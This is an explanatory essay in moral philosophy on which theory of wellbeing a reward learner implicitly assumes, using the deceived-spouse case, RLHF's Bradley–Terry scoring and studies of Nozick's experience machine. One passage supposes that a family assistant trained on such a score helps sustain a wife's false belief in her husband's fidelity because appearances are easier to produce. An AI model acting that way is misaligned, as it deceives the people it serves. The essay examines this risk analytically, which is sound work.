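# Which theory of wellbeing a reward learner assumes: hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists

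## Three theories of wellbeing and what a reward learner does

Philosophers use the word wellbeing for what is good for a person in itself, and not merely as a means to something else. Winning the lottery, for example, is good for most people only because of what the money lets them do. Philosophers disagree about which things are good for a person in themselves, and most of their answers fall under hedonism, desire-satisfaction theory or objective-list theory. The disagreement matters for reward learners, AI systems that infer a score from human behaviour or feedback and try to maximize it. When that score covers people's lives, it ranks some lives above others, and the ranking can fit one theory of wellbeing and conflict with another.

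The theories can lead to different judgments about the same marriage. Suppose a woman is happy with her husband, and much of her happiness depends on her belief that he is faithful. He has deceived her for years, but she doesn't suspect it and never will. Is her life going as well for her as she thinks? Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, counts the deceived spouse among the standard examples philosophers use to try to show that wellbeing depends on more than mental states, and cites L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) as one of the works in which the example appears.

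In an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) asks the reader to imagine a similar case, in which something she regards as an important part of her wellbeing, such as how other people feel about her, turns out to have been an elaborate deception. She would probably feel hurt and angry, and Sumner sees no way to explain this reaction unless the facts had mattered to her as well as the appearance. The spouse never discovers the deception, so the argument applies to her only through what she would feel if she did.

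Fletcher (2016), in *Knowing What's Good for You*, tells a more extreme version. Delphine believes that she has a loving husband, but the police are monitoring her because they have mistaken her for someone else. Her husband is an undercover officer who does not care about her at all, and her friends are undercover officers too. Fletcher thinks that she deserves pity however happy she is. He also concludes that her husband is in a better position than she is to know how well her life is going, which matters to anyone who collects feedback from people about their own lives.

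### The three theories

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. Pleasure includes every kind of enjoyment, and Jeremy Bentham, the classical source, measured it by its duration and intensity. The theory's main attraction is that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The case for hedonism is even stronger for pain. Sumner's example is trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder that causes sudden bursts of agonizing pain with no injury or other sign of disease. Only someone heavily committed to a rival theory would deny that such pain in itself makes a life go worse. Fletcher reports that hedonists will tend to consider the life of someone in Delphine's position very good as long as she never finds out, and exactly as good as an honest life that feels the same. The same goes for the deceived spouse.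 Hedonism is one form of experientialism, the family of theories on which wellbeing depends only on mental states. Some experientialists value conscious states for reasons other than their pleasantness, but if nothing in the spouse's mind would differ in an honest marriage, they too must rate her life as highly as they would if the marriage were honest.

Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants is the case. A desire is satisfied in the sense that a house satisfies the building code. Hawkins stresses that this has nothing to do with a feeling, or with knowing that the desired event occurred. The spouse wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes she has one, so on this theory her life is going worse than she thinks.

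The desire theory appeals to people partly because they think that what is good for a person must matter to her in some way. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, gives the example of Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is good for him and so learns a vast amount about insects. He doesn't care at all that he has this knowledge, and never will. Many readers judge that he gained no benefit. The theory also has a more practical appeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, desire theories became dominant with the rise of welfare economics because pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas people's choices seemed to make their preferences observable.

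Few philosophers defend the version of desire satisfaction theory in which every desire counts. Heathwood notes that the most common restriction is to things a person wants for their own sake. Other versions count only desires about her own life, or replace her actual desires with those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. None of these restrictions clearly excludes the spouse's desire for her husband's fidelity. She wants it for its own sake, it concerns her own life, and fuller information would probably not convince her that it had never been worth wanting.

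Objective-list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Theorists disagree about what belongs on the list and why. Perfectionists, following Aristotle, include whatever perfects human nature, while others see no need for a common explanation. One advantage of the theory is that calling health, love and freedom good for people sounds like common sense. It can also explain why a contented person's condition can seem like a misfortune. In an example from Thomas Nagel, which Heathwood quotes, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Nagel thinks most people would regard this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, though he does not mind it.

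If the list includes love, or knowledge of the main facts of one's own life, the deceived spouse is missing something good, even if she has stopped caring whether her husband is faithful. But the deception would not in itself make her worse off if the list contained only pleasure and professional achievement.

Derek Parfit set out the now-standard threefold division in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it can hide other ways of sorting the field. Hybrid theories, for instance, count a thing as beneficial only if it is both independently worthwhile and something the person wants or enjoys. Sumner's mature theory is also hard to place. He held that wellbeing is authentic happiness, which must, among other things, be informed. Hawkins reads this condition as counterfactual, so that a person's happiness is informed as long as learning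 the truth would not undermine it. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, applies this to a businessman whose wife, children and partner have all deceived him. On learning the truth he might call his past life a farce, or he might decide that it was great anyway, and on Sumner's theory he is entitled to either verdict. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, objects that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. An auditor may therefore find that a system's score does not closely resemble any of the three standard theories.

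### How a reward learner gets its score

Take an assistant that a family uses at home. It reads the shared calendar and the messages the family lets it see, answers questions, drafts replies and plans the week. Four terms describe its situation:

- The **state** is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, including the parts that nobody is looking at. It includes where the husband really is on Thursday evening.
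- An **observation** is the part of the state that reaches somebody. The assistant receives a calendar entry that reads "late meeting".
- The **policy** is the rule that leads from what the assistant has observed to what it does next.
- The **reward model** is a separate program that takes in a record of what the assistant did and returns a number, higher for better.

Developers fit the reward model to evidence from an evaluator, the person whose feedback trains the system, rather than writing its judgements by hand. The evaluator may be a member of the family or a contractor who will never meet them. She can rate what the assistant did or demonstrate the task so that the system can infer her goal, but most commonly she compares replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces two replies to the same request, the evaluator picks the better one, and the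 developers repeat this many thousands of times.

They then need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two replies, the model gives the probability that the evaluator picks $A$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If $A$ leads by one point, it is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Any information the model contains about what is good for people is therefore about which outcomes are better than others, and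 by how much.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and training changes the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more frequent. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The evaluator takes no part in this step, so the assistant improves only as measured by the reward the system has inferred.

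That score is an estimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes RLHF as learning an estimate of a user's presumed reward function from a dataset of stated preferences, and compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from observed behaviour. The paper expresses doubt that a reward function can adequately represent human values at all, and concludes that reward-based alignment suits only bounded, task-specific systems. The family assistant fits that description only in part, because it may be asked to help someone have a good marriage as well as to do bounded tasks like booking a plumber.

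### The theory that nobody chose

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out the three theories and their difficulties, including who should decide what goes on an objective list. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers designing AI to promote a person's wellbeing, and calls the economists' assumption that wellbeing results from satisfied preferences somewhat dubious. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends that developers not choose among the theories, because the goods they name support one another. Virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving those goals brings satisfaction and happiness.

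That advice is reasonable as long as the goods occur together, but in the case of the deceived spouse they do not. Call her actual life $F$, because her belief in her husband is false, and let $T$ be a life that feels the same to her at every moment but in which the belief is true. A reward model that scores both lives must score them either equally or unequally. If $r(T) = r(F)$, the score treats this pair as hedonism does. If $r(T) > r(F)$, it behaves like a desire-satisfaction theory or like an objective list that includes love or knowledge, and one pair of lives cannot show which. $r(F)$ could also be higher, for example if the model has learned to reward flowers and husbands who feel guilty buy more of them. None of the three theories implies that $F$ is better for her than $T$ if the two lives really feel the same.

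A reward learner's implicit assumption about wellbeing is the ordering that its fitted score gives to lives like these. Its developers need not hold any theory of wellbeing, and the system need not contain any statement about what makes a life good. The family assistant's reward model scores replies rather than whole lives, but different replies lead to different lives, so a policy trained to prefer some replies will in effect prefer some of the lives that follow.

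RLHF learns from preferences, but this does not show that it assumes wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences. An evaluator's choice between two replies records what she preferred given what she could see, while on the desire theory, her wellbeing depends on whether what she wants is actually the case. A gap in the direction the spouse favours also does not prove that the score tracks the spouse's good. Heathwood separates what is good for a person from what makes the world better and from what is morally upright, but a reward model returns one number that may mix all three. If it ranks $T$ above $F$, the reason may be only that evaluators dislike lying, whoever benefits from it.

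For most of history, how anyone would rank $T$ against $F$ made little practical difference, because lasting deception on this scale was difficult. In Delphine's case, deceiving one woman takes a squad of police officers working full time. Petersen, drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, observes that people in such a position would usually find out, by accident or because those around them are not good enough actors. By far the most dependable way to give a wife the experience of a faithful marriage was for her husband to be faithful. A hedonist and a desire theorist advising the couple would have disagreed about why fidelity mattered but mostly given the same advice.

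Software that can write a tender message in the husband's style, or supply a plausible account of his Thursday evenings, makes the appearance of a good marriage much easier to produce without making a good marriage any easier to achieve. (The limiting case is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on demand.) Suppose the family assistant could either help the couple repair their marriage, which is slow and may fail, or help keep the wife's picture of it intact. If both results get the same score, training will favour whichever one the assistant can reach more reliably and with less effort, which will often be the appearance. A higher score for actually repairing the marriage helps only if the gap is large enough to make up for the repair's greater effort and risk of failure, and the gap has to grow as appearances get easier to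 produce.

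## Telling the theories apart with four cases and the experience machine

The wife believes her husband is faithful in both the honest marriage and the deceived one, so comparing them cannot show whether a score is higher because he is faithful or because she is right about him. To separate the two, we also need cases where she believes he is unfaithful, one in which she has discovered a real affair and one in which she wrongly suspects him.

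### Scoring four marriages

Suppose a wife always wants a faithful husband and enjoys her marriage only while she believes she has one. Let $s$ be 1 if her husband is faithful and 0 if he is not, and let $b$ be 1 if she believes he is faithful and 0 if she believes he is not. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, compares four lives built in nearly the same way. A woman's desire is either satisfied or frustrated, and she either knows which or never finds out.

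Each theory then becomes a rule for scoring the marriage:

- Hedonism gives the score $b$, because her pleasure follows her belief.
- Desire-satisfaction theory gives the score $s$, because what she wants is his fidelity.
- A view that values knowledge alone gives a score $K$, which is 1 when $s = b$ and 0 otherwise. As a formula, $K = 1 - (s - b)^2$.
- An objective-list theory gives a weighted sum, $p\,b + f\,s + k\,K$, where $p$, $f$ and $k$ are the weights on pleasure, a faithful marriage and knowledge.

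The table uses the illustrative weights $p = 0.5$, $f = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$. No theorist is committed to these values.

| Case | $s$ | $b$ | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Knowledge alone | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest marriage: he is faithful and she believes it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| False suspicion: he is faithful but she believes he is not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
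| Deception: he is unfaithful but she believes he is faithful | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discovered affair: he is unfaithful and she knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each theory uses its own scale. The deceived spouse scores 1 under hedonism and 0.5 under the objective list, but this doesn't mean that she is twice as well off under hedonism.

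The knowledge column looks odd, since it puts a discovered affair level with a happy marriage. Hawkins describes such a pure view only to make a contrast vivid, and allows that a plausible theory may value both the facts of a person's life and her knowledge of them. She thinks philosophers have tended to overlook the second possibility. In the familiar story, hedonism fails because it ignores the world outside the mind, and desire theory is the obvious replacement. But someone who pities the deceived spouse may be thinking of how little she knows about her own marriage, rather than of what her husband does on Thursday evenings. A theory of this kind must also say which knowledge counts. Hawkins sees little value for herself in knowing how many ants live in her backyard. (The score $K$ is cruder than her version, because it rewards any true belief, including a lucky guess.)

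The 0.3 for false suspicion may also look odd, because it implies that a husband's fidelity benefits a woman who is convinced he is cheating on her. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, argues that objective goods can benefit people who are unaware of the benefit. His example is people who never think of their close family ties as part of what makes their lives good, and later realize that these ties had been good for them all along. These people failed to notice a good they had, whereas the suspicious wife is certain that she lacks one, so an objective-list theorist could reasonably give fidelity a much smaller weight in her case.

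In the top row every column shows a 1. When a wife's belief is true and she is glad of it, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists all agree that this part of her life is going as well as it can. Ordinary marriages are therefore a poor place to look for differences between the theories. Suppose that $b = s$ in every life that somebody compares, so that wives are always right about their husbands. Only the honest marriage and the discovered affair then appear, $K$ is always 1, and the objective-list score reduces to

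$$(p + f)\,s + k$$

In any comparison $k$ cancels, leaving only the sum $p + f$. Hedonism assigns that whole sum to $p$, and a desire theory assigns it to $f$. Both fit the comparisons perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind, however many, could not tell them apart. Such comparisons count against valuing knowledge alone, since almost everyone would rather have the honest marriage.

Two comparisons in which belief stays the same while the fact changes do separate the weights:

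$$\text{honest marriage} - \text{deception} = f + k$$

$$\text{false suspicion} - \text{discovered affair} = f - k$$

The weight $f$ is half the sum of these two gaps, and $k$ is half their difference. With the weights in the table, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.1, so we recover $f = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$. If both gaps are zero, the score depends only on what the wife believes, as hedonism implies.

The usual examples of deceived spouses, false friends and imaginary achievements supply only the first comparison. The second is between two equally unhappy women who each believe that their husband is unfaithful, though only one is right. A hedonist considers them equally well off. Someone who thinks the mistaken woman is better off values the husband's fidelity itself, while someone who thinks the other woman is better off, because at least she is not mistaken about her own life, values knowledge.

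The four cases have limits of their own. A hybrid theory might hold that fidelity is good for the wife only if she also enjoys it, which gives the honest marriage a score of 1 and the other three cases 0. (Desire theories that require her to be aware that her desire is satisfied give the same four scores.) But those are also the scores of an objective list that weights pleasure, fidelity and knowledge equally, because

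$$s\,b = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + s + K) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and subtracting the same half point from every life makes no difference to any comparison. Nor can the cases separate a desire theory from a list on which a faithful marriage is the only item, since the wife wants fidelity in all four. For that, she would have to stop caring about his fidelity, which would then count only on the list.

### Nozick's argument

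The four marriages vary one belief at a time. In the experience machine, nearly everything a person believes about her present life is false, and her experiences are as good as possible. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate someone's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She chooses the experiences in advance but doesn't remember choosing them once she is inside. In a 1989 version, other people can use such machines too, so she needn't stay out to help them.

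Would you plug in for life? Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do things and to be a certain way, and not just to have the experience of it. Hawkins sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If some form of experientialism is true, most people who consider the machine will want to plug in.
2. Most people who consider the machine do not want to plug in.
3. Therefore no form of experientialism is true.

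The conclusion also applies to experientialism, the broader view that only mental states matter for wellbeing. Hawkins repeats James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness refused painkillers because they dulled his mind. If that was a sensible choice for him, pleasure cannot be the only mental state worth having, but experientialism might still be true. The experience machine challenges both views, because it can supply clear thinking as easily as pleasure. Whichever mental states an experientialist values, the machine offers more of them than any real life is likely to contain.

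Hawkins accepts that if experientialism were true, the machine would be the best choice for a person's own good. Her main objection is to the first premise. Experientialism is a theory about what is good for people, and it does not predict that they will want whatever is best for them. People care about others, and they stubbornly want to know things, even ones they would be better off not knowing. Hawkins says she would refuse the machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, which she would want to know whether or not it was good for her. Some people also doubt that the machine would work. Refusing for any of these reasons is not evidence that life inside would be worse for the person who lives it.

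To count only the refusals that are about a person's own good, someone would have to separate the reasons that concern wellbeing from those that do not. That requires a theory of wellbeing, which is what is in dispute.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends a more modest version of the argument, in which the best explanation of why so many people care about living in reality for its own sake may be that it really is good for them. This doesn't follow with certainty, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't prove that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. The argument also depends on other explanations being less plausible. If people refuse the machine out of habit, or because the tank sounds horrible, we can explain their refusal without supposing that living in reality is good for them.

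Hawkins also argues that to reject experientialism, it is enough to deny that life in the machine is the best life, or tied for best. A person can deny this and still think that it is better than many real lives. She thinks many people miss this and assume that Nozick's opponents lose only if life in the machine is terrible. Her students often reply that a homeless orphan in a slum might do well to plug in, and they take this as a defence of hedonism. She agrees about the orphan but not about hedonism. With the weights in the table, the deceived spouse scores 0.5 on an objective list, and would score 0.2 if she discovered the affair. Preferring an illusion to a miserable truth therefore doesn't show that a person values only pleasure.

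### Two lives that feel the same

Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, removes the choice and compares two completed lives. In Hawkins's retelling, Molly and Polly are identical twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Scientists take Polly away just after birth and connect her to a machine, where she has exactly the experiences Molly has, moment for moment, and she also dies content at 100. An experientialist has to call the two lives equally good. Most people who reject experientialism will say Molly's was better.

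This version avoids most of the earlier trouble. Nobody has to leave a life she has already begun, and there is no future in which the machine could break down. Since neither Polly nor the reader makes a choice, desires unrelated to wellbeing are also less likely to affect the judgment. But the comparison has the same structure as the one between the honest marriage and the deception, so it has the same ambiguity. Molly and Polly both want to visit Japan at one point, but Polly only seems to go, while Molly really does. Polly's life may be worse because her desire is frustrated or because she is wrong about where she has been, and we can learn only the sum $f + k$ from the comparison.

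According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think moral judgement distorts even this comparison. Only the life in the real world does any good for other people, so readers may prefer it because it is more admirable, not because it is better for the person living it. This objection applies less to the two marriages, since the wife can do as much for others in either. But her husband wrongs her in one of them, which can also distort readers' judgement. If readers make the same judgement about both pairs, that is better evidence than their judgement about either pair alone.

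Some experientialists may deny that the twins' experiences are the same. According to externalism, what a mental state is about depends partly on facts outside the person's head, so actually writing a novel and seeming to write one are different experiences even if the writer cannot tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if facts she is unaware of can change the content of her experience, it is hard to see why they could not affect its value directly.

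The encyclopedia considers another reply stronger. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in their friends, reading or games and think these are worthwhile apart from the pleasure. A hedonist can therefore expect people to believe that real friendship matters for its own sake, and can even welcome the belief, while holding that it is false. If this is right, the belief would be common whether or not hedonism were true, so its popularity is little evidence against hedonism. However, the reply doesn't show that the belief is false, and the encyclopedia treats the result as a standoff. It also criticizes the habit of dismissing hedonism after a quick mention of the machine as methodologically unsound.

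### What people choose when researchers ask them

Hawkins wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had rigorously tested Nozick's original example. But Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, had already put it to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of the 79 who answered (about 84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants preferred reality. Nozick was therefore right about what most people say. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored the terms of the example, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

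In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes, and found evidence that it does not. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misread or resisted the scenario. One philosopher said he refused because his girlfriend would be sad. The PhilPapers survey also asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the machine, so its results are open to the same doubts.

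In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine and could now leave it. He split them into three groups of 24 and described the life outside to two of them. When the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 3 students (13%) wanted to leave. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 12 (50%) did. In the group given no description, 13 (54%) did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version only.

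De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People want to stay where they think or imagine they already are, whether that is reality or a machine. De Brigard still holds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that such biases, along with risk aversion, undermine Nozick's reading of the refusals.

His results support a narrower conclusion. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's version does not remove the bias, since the machine is the status quo in his cases and the bias now favours it. Hawkins adds that the machine in these cases has produced the student's ordinary life so far, with its good and bad parts, rather than perfect experiences, so a wish to stay in it suggests at most that such a life is not terrible. Basil Smith objects that the student would lose every relationship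 she has if she left, which is a good reason to hesitate rather than a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. In his final version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of the 77 who answered, about 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

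Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks this difference of roughly 40 points into three steps. Rewriting the scenario to reduce irrelevant factors accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving Boris a history split equally between the machine and reality for 12. If only the split history removes status quo bias, the bias explains less than a third of the difference. If choosing for a stranger also removes some of it, the share could be as high as 60%.

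Weijers concluded that his version is not strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. Rowland thinks it does not really test them, because the machine offers Boris much more pleasure as well as less reality. He therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The real life was chosen by 73 of them. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

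The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too harsh in calling it a serious mistake that Rowland offered no box for "equally good", the answer a hedonist would want to give. He asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most of the explanations were that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the boxes.

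What the missing box does hide is how much reality matters to these people. Let $x$ be the extra pleasure that the machine offers Boris, $p$ the weight on pleasure, and $r$ the weight on living in reality. The machine is better for him if

$$p\,x > r$$

Rowland set $x$ at zero, so anyone who gives reality any weight at all will choose it, even if that weight is tiny. Weijers made $x$ large, and a small majority thought it large enough. The two results fit together if many people value both pleasure and reality and differ in how they weigh them. De Brigard's numbers fit as well, since many more of his students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. (Rowland changed other details of the story too, and his participants were not first-year students, so the extra pleasure may not explain the whole difference between his result and Weijers's.)

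Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists as arguing from the surveys that the widespread intuition Nozick assumed does not exist, because different versions of the machine produce different majorities. But if people value both pleasure and reality, majorities should change when the amount of pleasure on offer changes. To support their claim, hedonists need cases in which answers change although everything that could matter to the person's good stays the same. Some of the evidence is like that. Löhr notes that certain people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and it is hard to see what about the machine could make it good only for strangers.

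In a 2018 study, Weijers looked at what people would miss in the machine. He asked 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062, where they would meet only simulated people, and 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. In this group, 68% said they should accept. Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. That may be too strong, because reality without any family or friends would also be less pleasant, and a machine that everyone you know has chosen may seem safer. Still, the result suggests that much of what people call contact with reality is contact with particular people. Similarly, the deceived spouse presumably wants her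 husband's loyalty more than truth in general.

The study also found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the first offer. Weijers warns that he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

Hindriks and Douven found another large shift when they replaced the machine with a pill. In their study, 29% of participants chose the machine, but 53% were willing to take a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their general functioning. The experience pill changes how a person feels without changing what she perceives, so these results don't show that people object to tanks and electrodes rather than to false experience. If the wife in the discovered affair took this pill, she would still know about the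 affair but would feel much better. It is an open question whether that would be good for her, because her feelings would not suit her circumstances, but her beliefs about those circumstances would all be true.

### Judging people who are happy and deceived

Researchers have also asked people directly about others who are happy but mistaken about their lives. In early informal surveys, Dan Haybron described a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* reports that people said the man was happy but did not have wellbeing. Haybron warns in his own summary, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, that his methods were primitive and that the results need larger samples.

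In later studies, reported in *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) examined how people apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life" when someone's state of mind and outward circumstances vary. People's use of all the terms depended far more on state of mind than on circumstances. The two findings are compatible, since outward facts can make some difference while mattering much less than feelings. In the terms of the table, ordinary speakers would give $f$ and $k$ some weight, but much less than $p$. That would weaken the argument that the deceived spouse case shows most people decisively reject hedonism, though it would not show that people accept it.

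In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) gave participants stories about people who take part in socially approved wrongdoing against outsiders. A large majority were much less willing to say that a person of bad character had a good life, but their judgements about whether the person was happy did not change. Asking whether the deceived spouse has a good life, rather than whether the spouse is happy, may therefore produce an answer that is partly about morality.

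Asking people about the principle directly is no more reliable. Weijers reports that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event can make their lives better or worse if they never experience its effects. They then often contradict themselves when he asks about a particular case, such as an insult behind their backs that never affects them noticeably.

### Whether a poll could settle the theory

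Surveying users would not let a designer avoid the philosophical question of how a reward learner should treat the deceived spouse. The weights that users' answers implied for pleasure, fidelity and knowledge would probably depend on the survey's wording. The share of people who chose the experience machine was about 10% in Rowland's version, 55% in Weijers's story about Boris and 68% when family and friends had already left. To choose a fair wording, the designer would first need to know which considerations bear on a person's good. Hawkins raises the same difficulty about sorting reasons for refusing the machine.

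Status quo bias also makes the timing of the poll matter. People who have never lived with convincing artificial experiences answer with reality as their status quo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the majority who prefer reality may one day disappear as virtual reality becomes more familiar. If an assistant had already given its users comforting appearances for several years, they would be closer to the position of De Brigard's students, and a majority might vote to keep the appearances even if most of them would have refused at the start. Neither vote is obviously the correct one.

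Even a poll with none of these faults would only measure what people believe about wellbeing, and a majority can be wrong about that. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every theory of wellbeing, including hedonism, ultimately rests on reflective judgement, so the considered judgements of many people are some evidence. Rowland's survey is probably the most useful example, because it holds pleasure equal and asks about Boris's own good. It supports giving reality some positive weight but doesn't show how much, which a designer would also need to know.

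To measure the weight, she would have to vary the pleasure. She could describe an honest marriage with a fixed amount of happiness in it, then a deceived marriage that is slightly happier, then one that is happier still, and record the point at which each person switches. If someone finds the two marriages equally good for the wife when the deceived one contains $x$ more units of pleasure, then for that person

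$$f + k = p\,x$$

De Brigard's prison and Monaco versions are a crude form of this test, with only a few steps and a different group of students at each step. A better test would probably reveal a wide spread of answers. Weijers's students split almost evenly over Boris, and an average of their weights might match the views of very few of them.

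## Deciding whether a satisfied desire must be experienced to count

The standard desire theory scores a marriage by $s$ alone. A wife who wants a faithful husband and has one is better off for it, even if she is convinced that he is cheating. Some desire theorists find that hard to accept and have changed the theory so that her beliefs matter. One version requires only that she believe she has what she wants, which gives the score $b$. Another requires that she both have it and believe she does, which gives the product $s\,b$.

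The three scores agree whenever the wife is right about her husband. If she is deceived, only $b$ is 1, and if she wrongly suspects him, only $s$ is 1. A designer who aims to satisfy people's desires still has to choose among the three scores, and could easily do so without noticing.

### Two claims called the experience requirement

James Griffin coined the phrase "experience requirement" in *Well-Being* (1986) for a condition that mental state theories accept and desire theories give up. Hawkins points out that philosophers have since used it for two different claims. Some mean that a life cannot be good without good experiences. Others, closer to Griffin's usage, mean that anything that affects a person's wellbeing must enter her experience.

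Sumner accepts that wellbeing requires good experience but rejects the claim that only what a person experiences can affect her wellbeing. On his theory of authentic happiness, a person is well off only if she judges her life to be good and feels good, and her happiness must not depend on false information or on values that are not really her own. A husband's affair can therefore make his wife worse off than she thinks, even if it never enters her experience. Sumner described himself as putting the experience requirement back into the theory of wellbeing, but he did so only in the sense that good experience is necessary.

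As Hawkins notes, this makes his theory asymmetrical. A person can be worse off than she thinks, but never better off, because no hidden fact can make up for a lack of happiness.

Hawkins recommends keeping the phrase for the claim about what must enter experience, and from here on it has only that meaning.

### Strangers, atoms and a smuggled manuscript

Most of the case for requiring that a satisfied desire be experienced comes from desires whose satisfaction doesn't seem to benefit the person who has them. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease. Out of sympathy, he strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears about it. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives another example, in which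 the number of atoms in the universe is prime and someone wants it to be.

One explanation of what went wrong in these cases is that the desires have nothing to do with the person's own life. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a precise version by Mark Overvold, who counts a desire only if what the person wants could not be the case at a time when that person did not exist. Parfit's desire does not count, because the stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists. The deceived spouse's desire still counts, because a man cannot be faithful to a wife who doesn't exist.

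Heathwood thinks this own-life view excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems good for them even though the team could win without them. Heathwood (2019) adds in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that no hedonist would ignore the pleasure a fan takes in the victory, so a desire theorist should not ignore the corresponding desire. He is inclined to reject most of the restrictions philosophers have proposed. He counts desires for whatever genuinely attracts a person, but not for what she is merely disposed to pursue.

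The own-life view may also exclude too little. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, supposes that Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about Parfit's own life, but anyone who thought the original desire was irrelevant to his wellbeing will think the same of this one. Defenders of the own-life view need to explain when a desire is really about someone's life, and Lukas knows of no plausible explanation.

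Lukas is more sympathetic to a suggestion of Griffin's. Griffin wants a stranger on a train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prosperity is one of his central ends, on which the success of his life depends. It is hard to say what makes an end central. Wanting something intensely is not enough, because Lukas intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit and this is not one of his ends. Perhaps the person must also be trying to bring about what they want.

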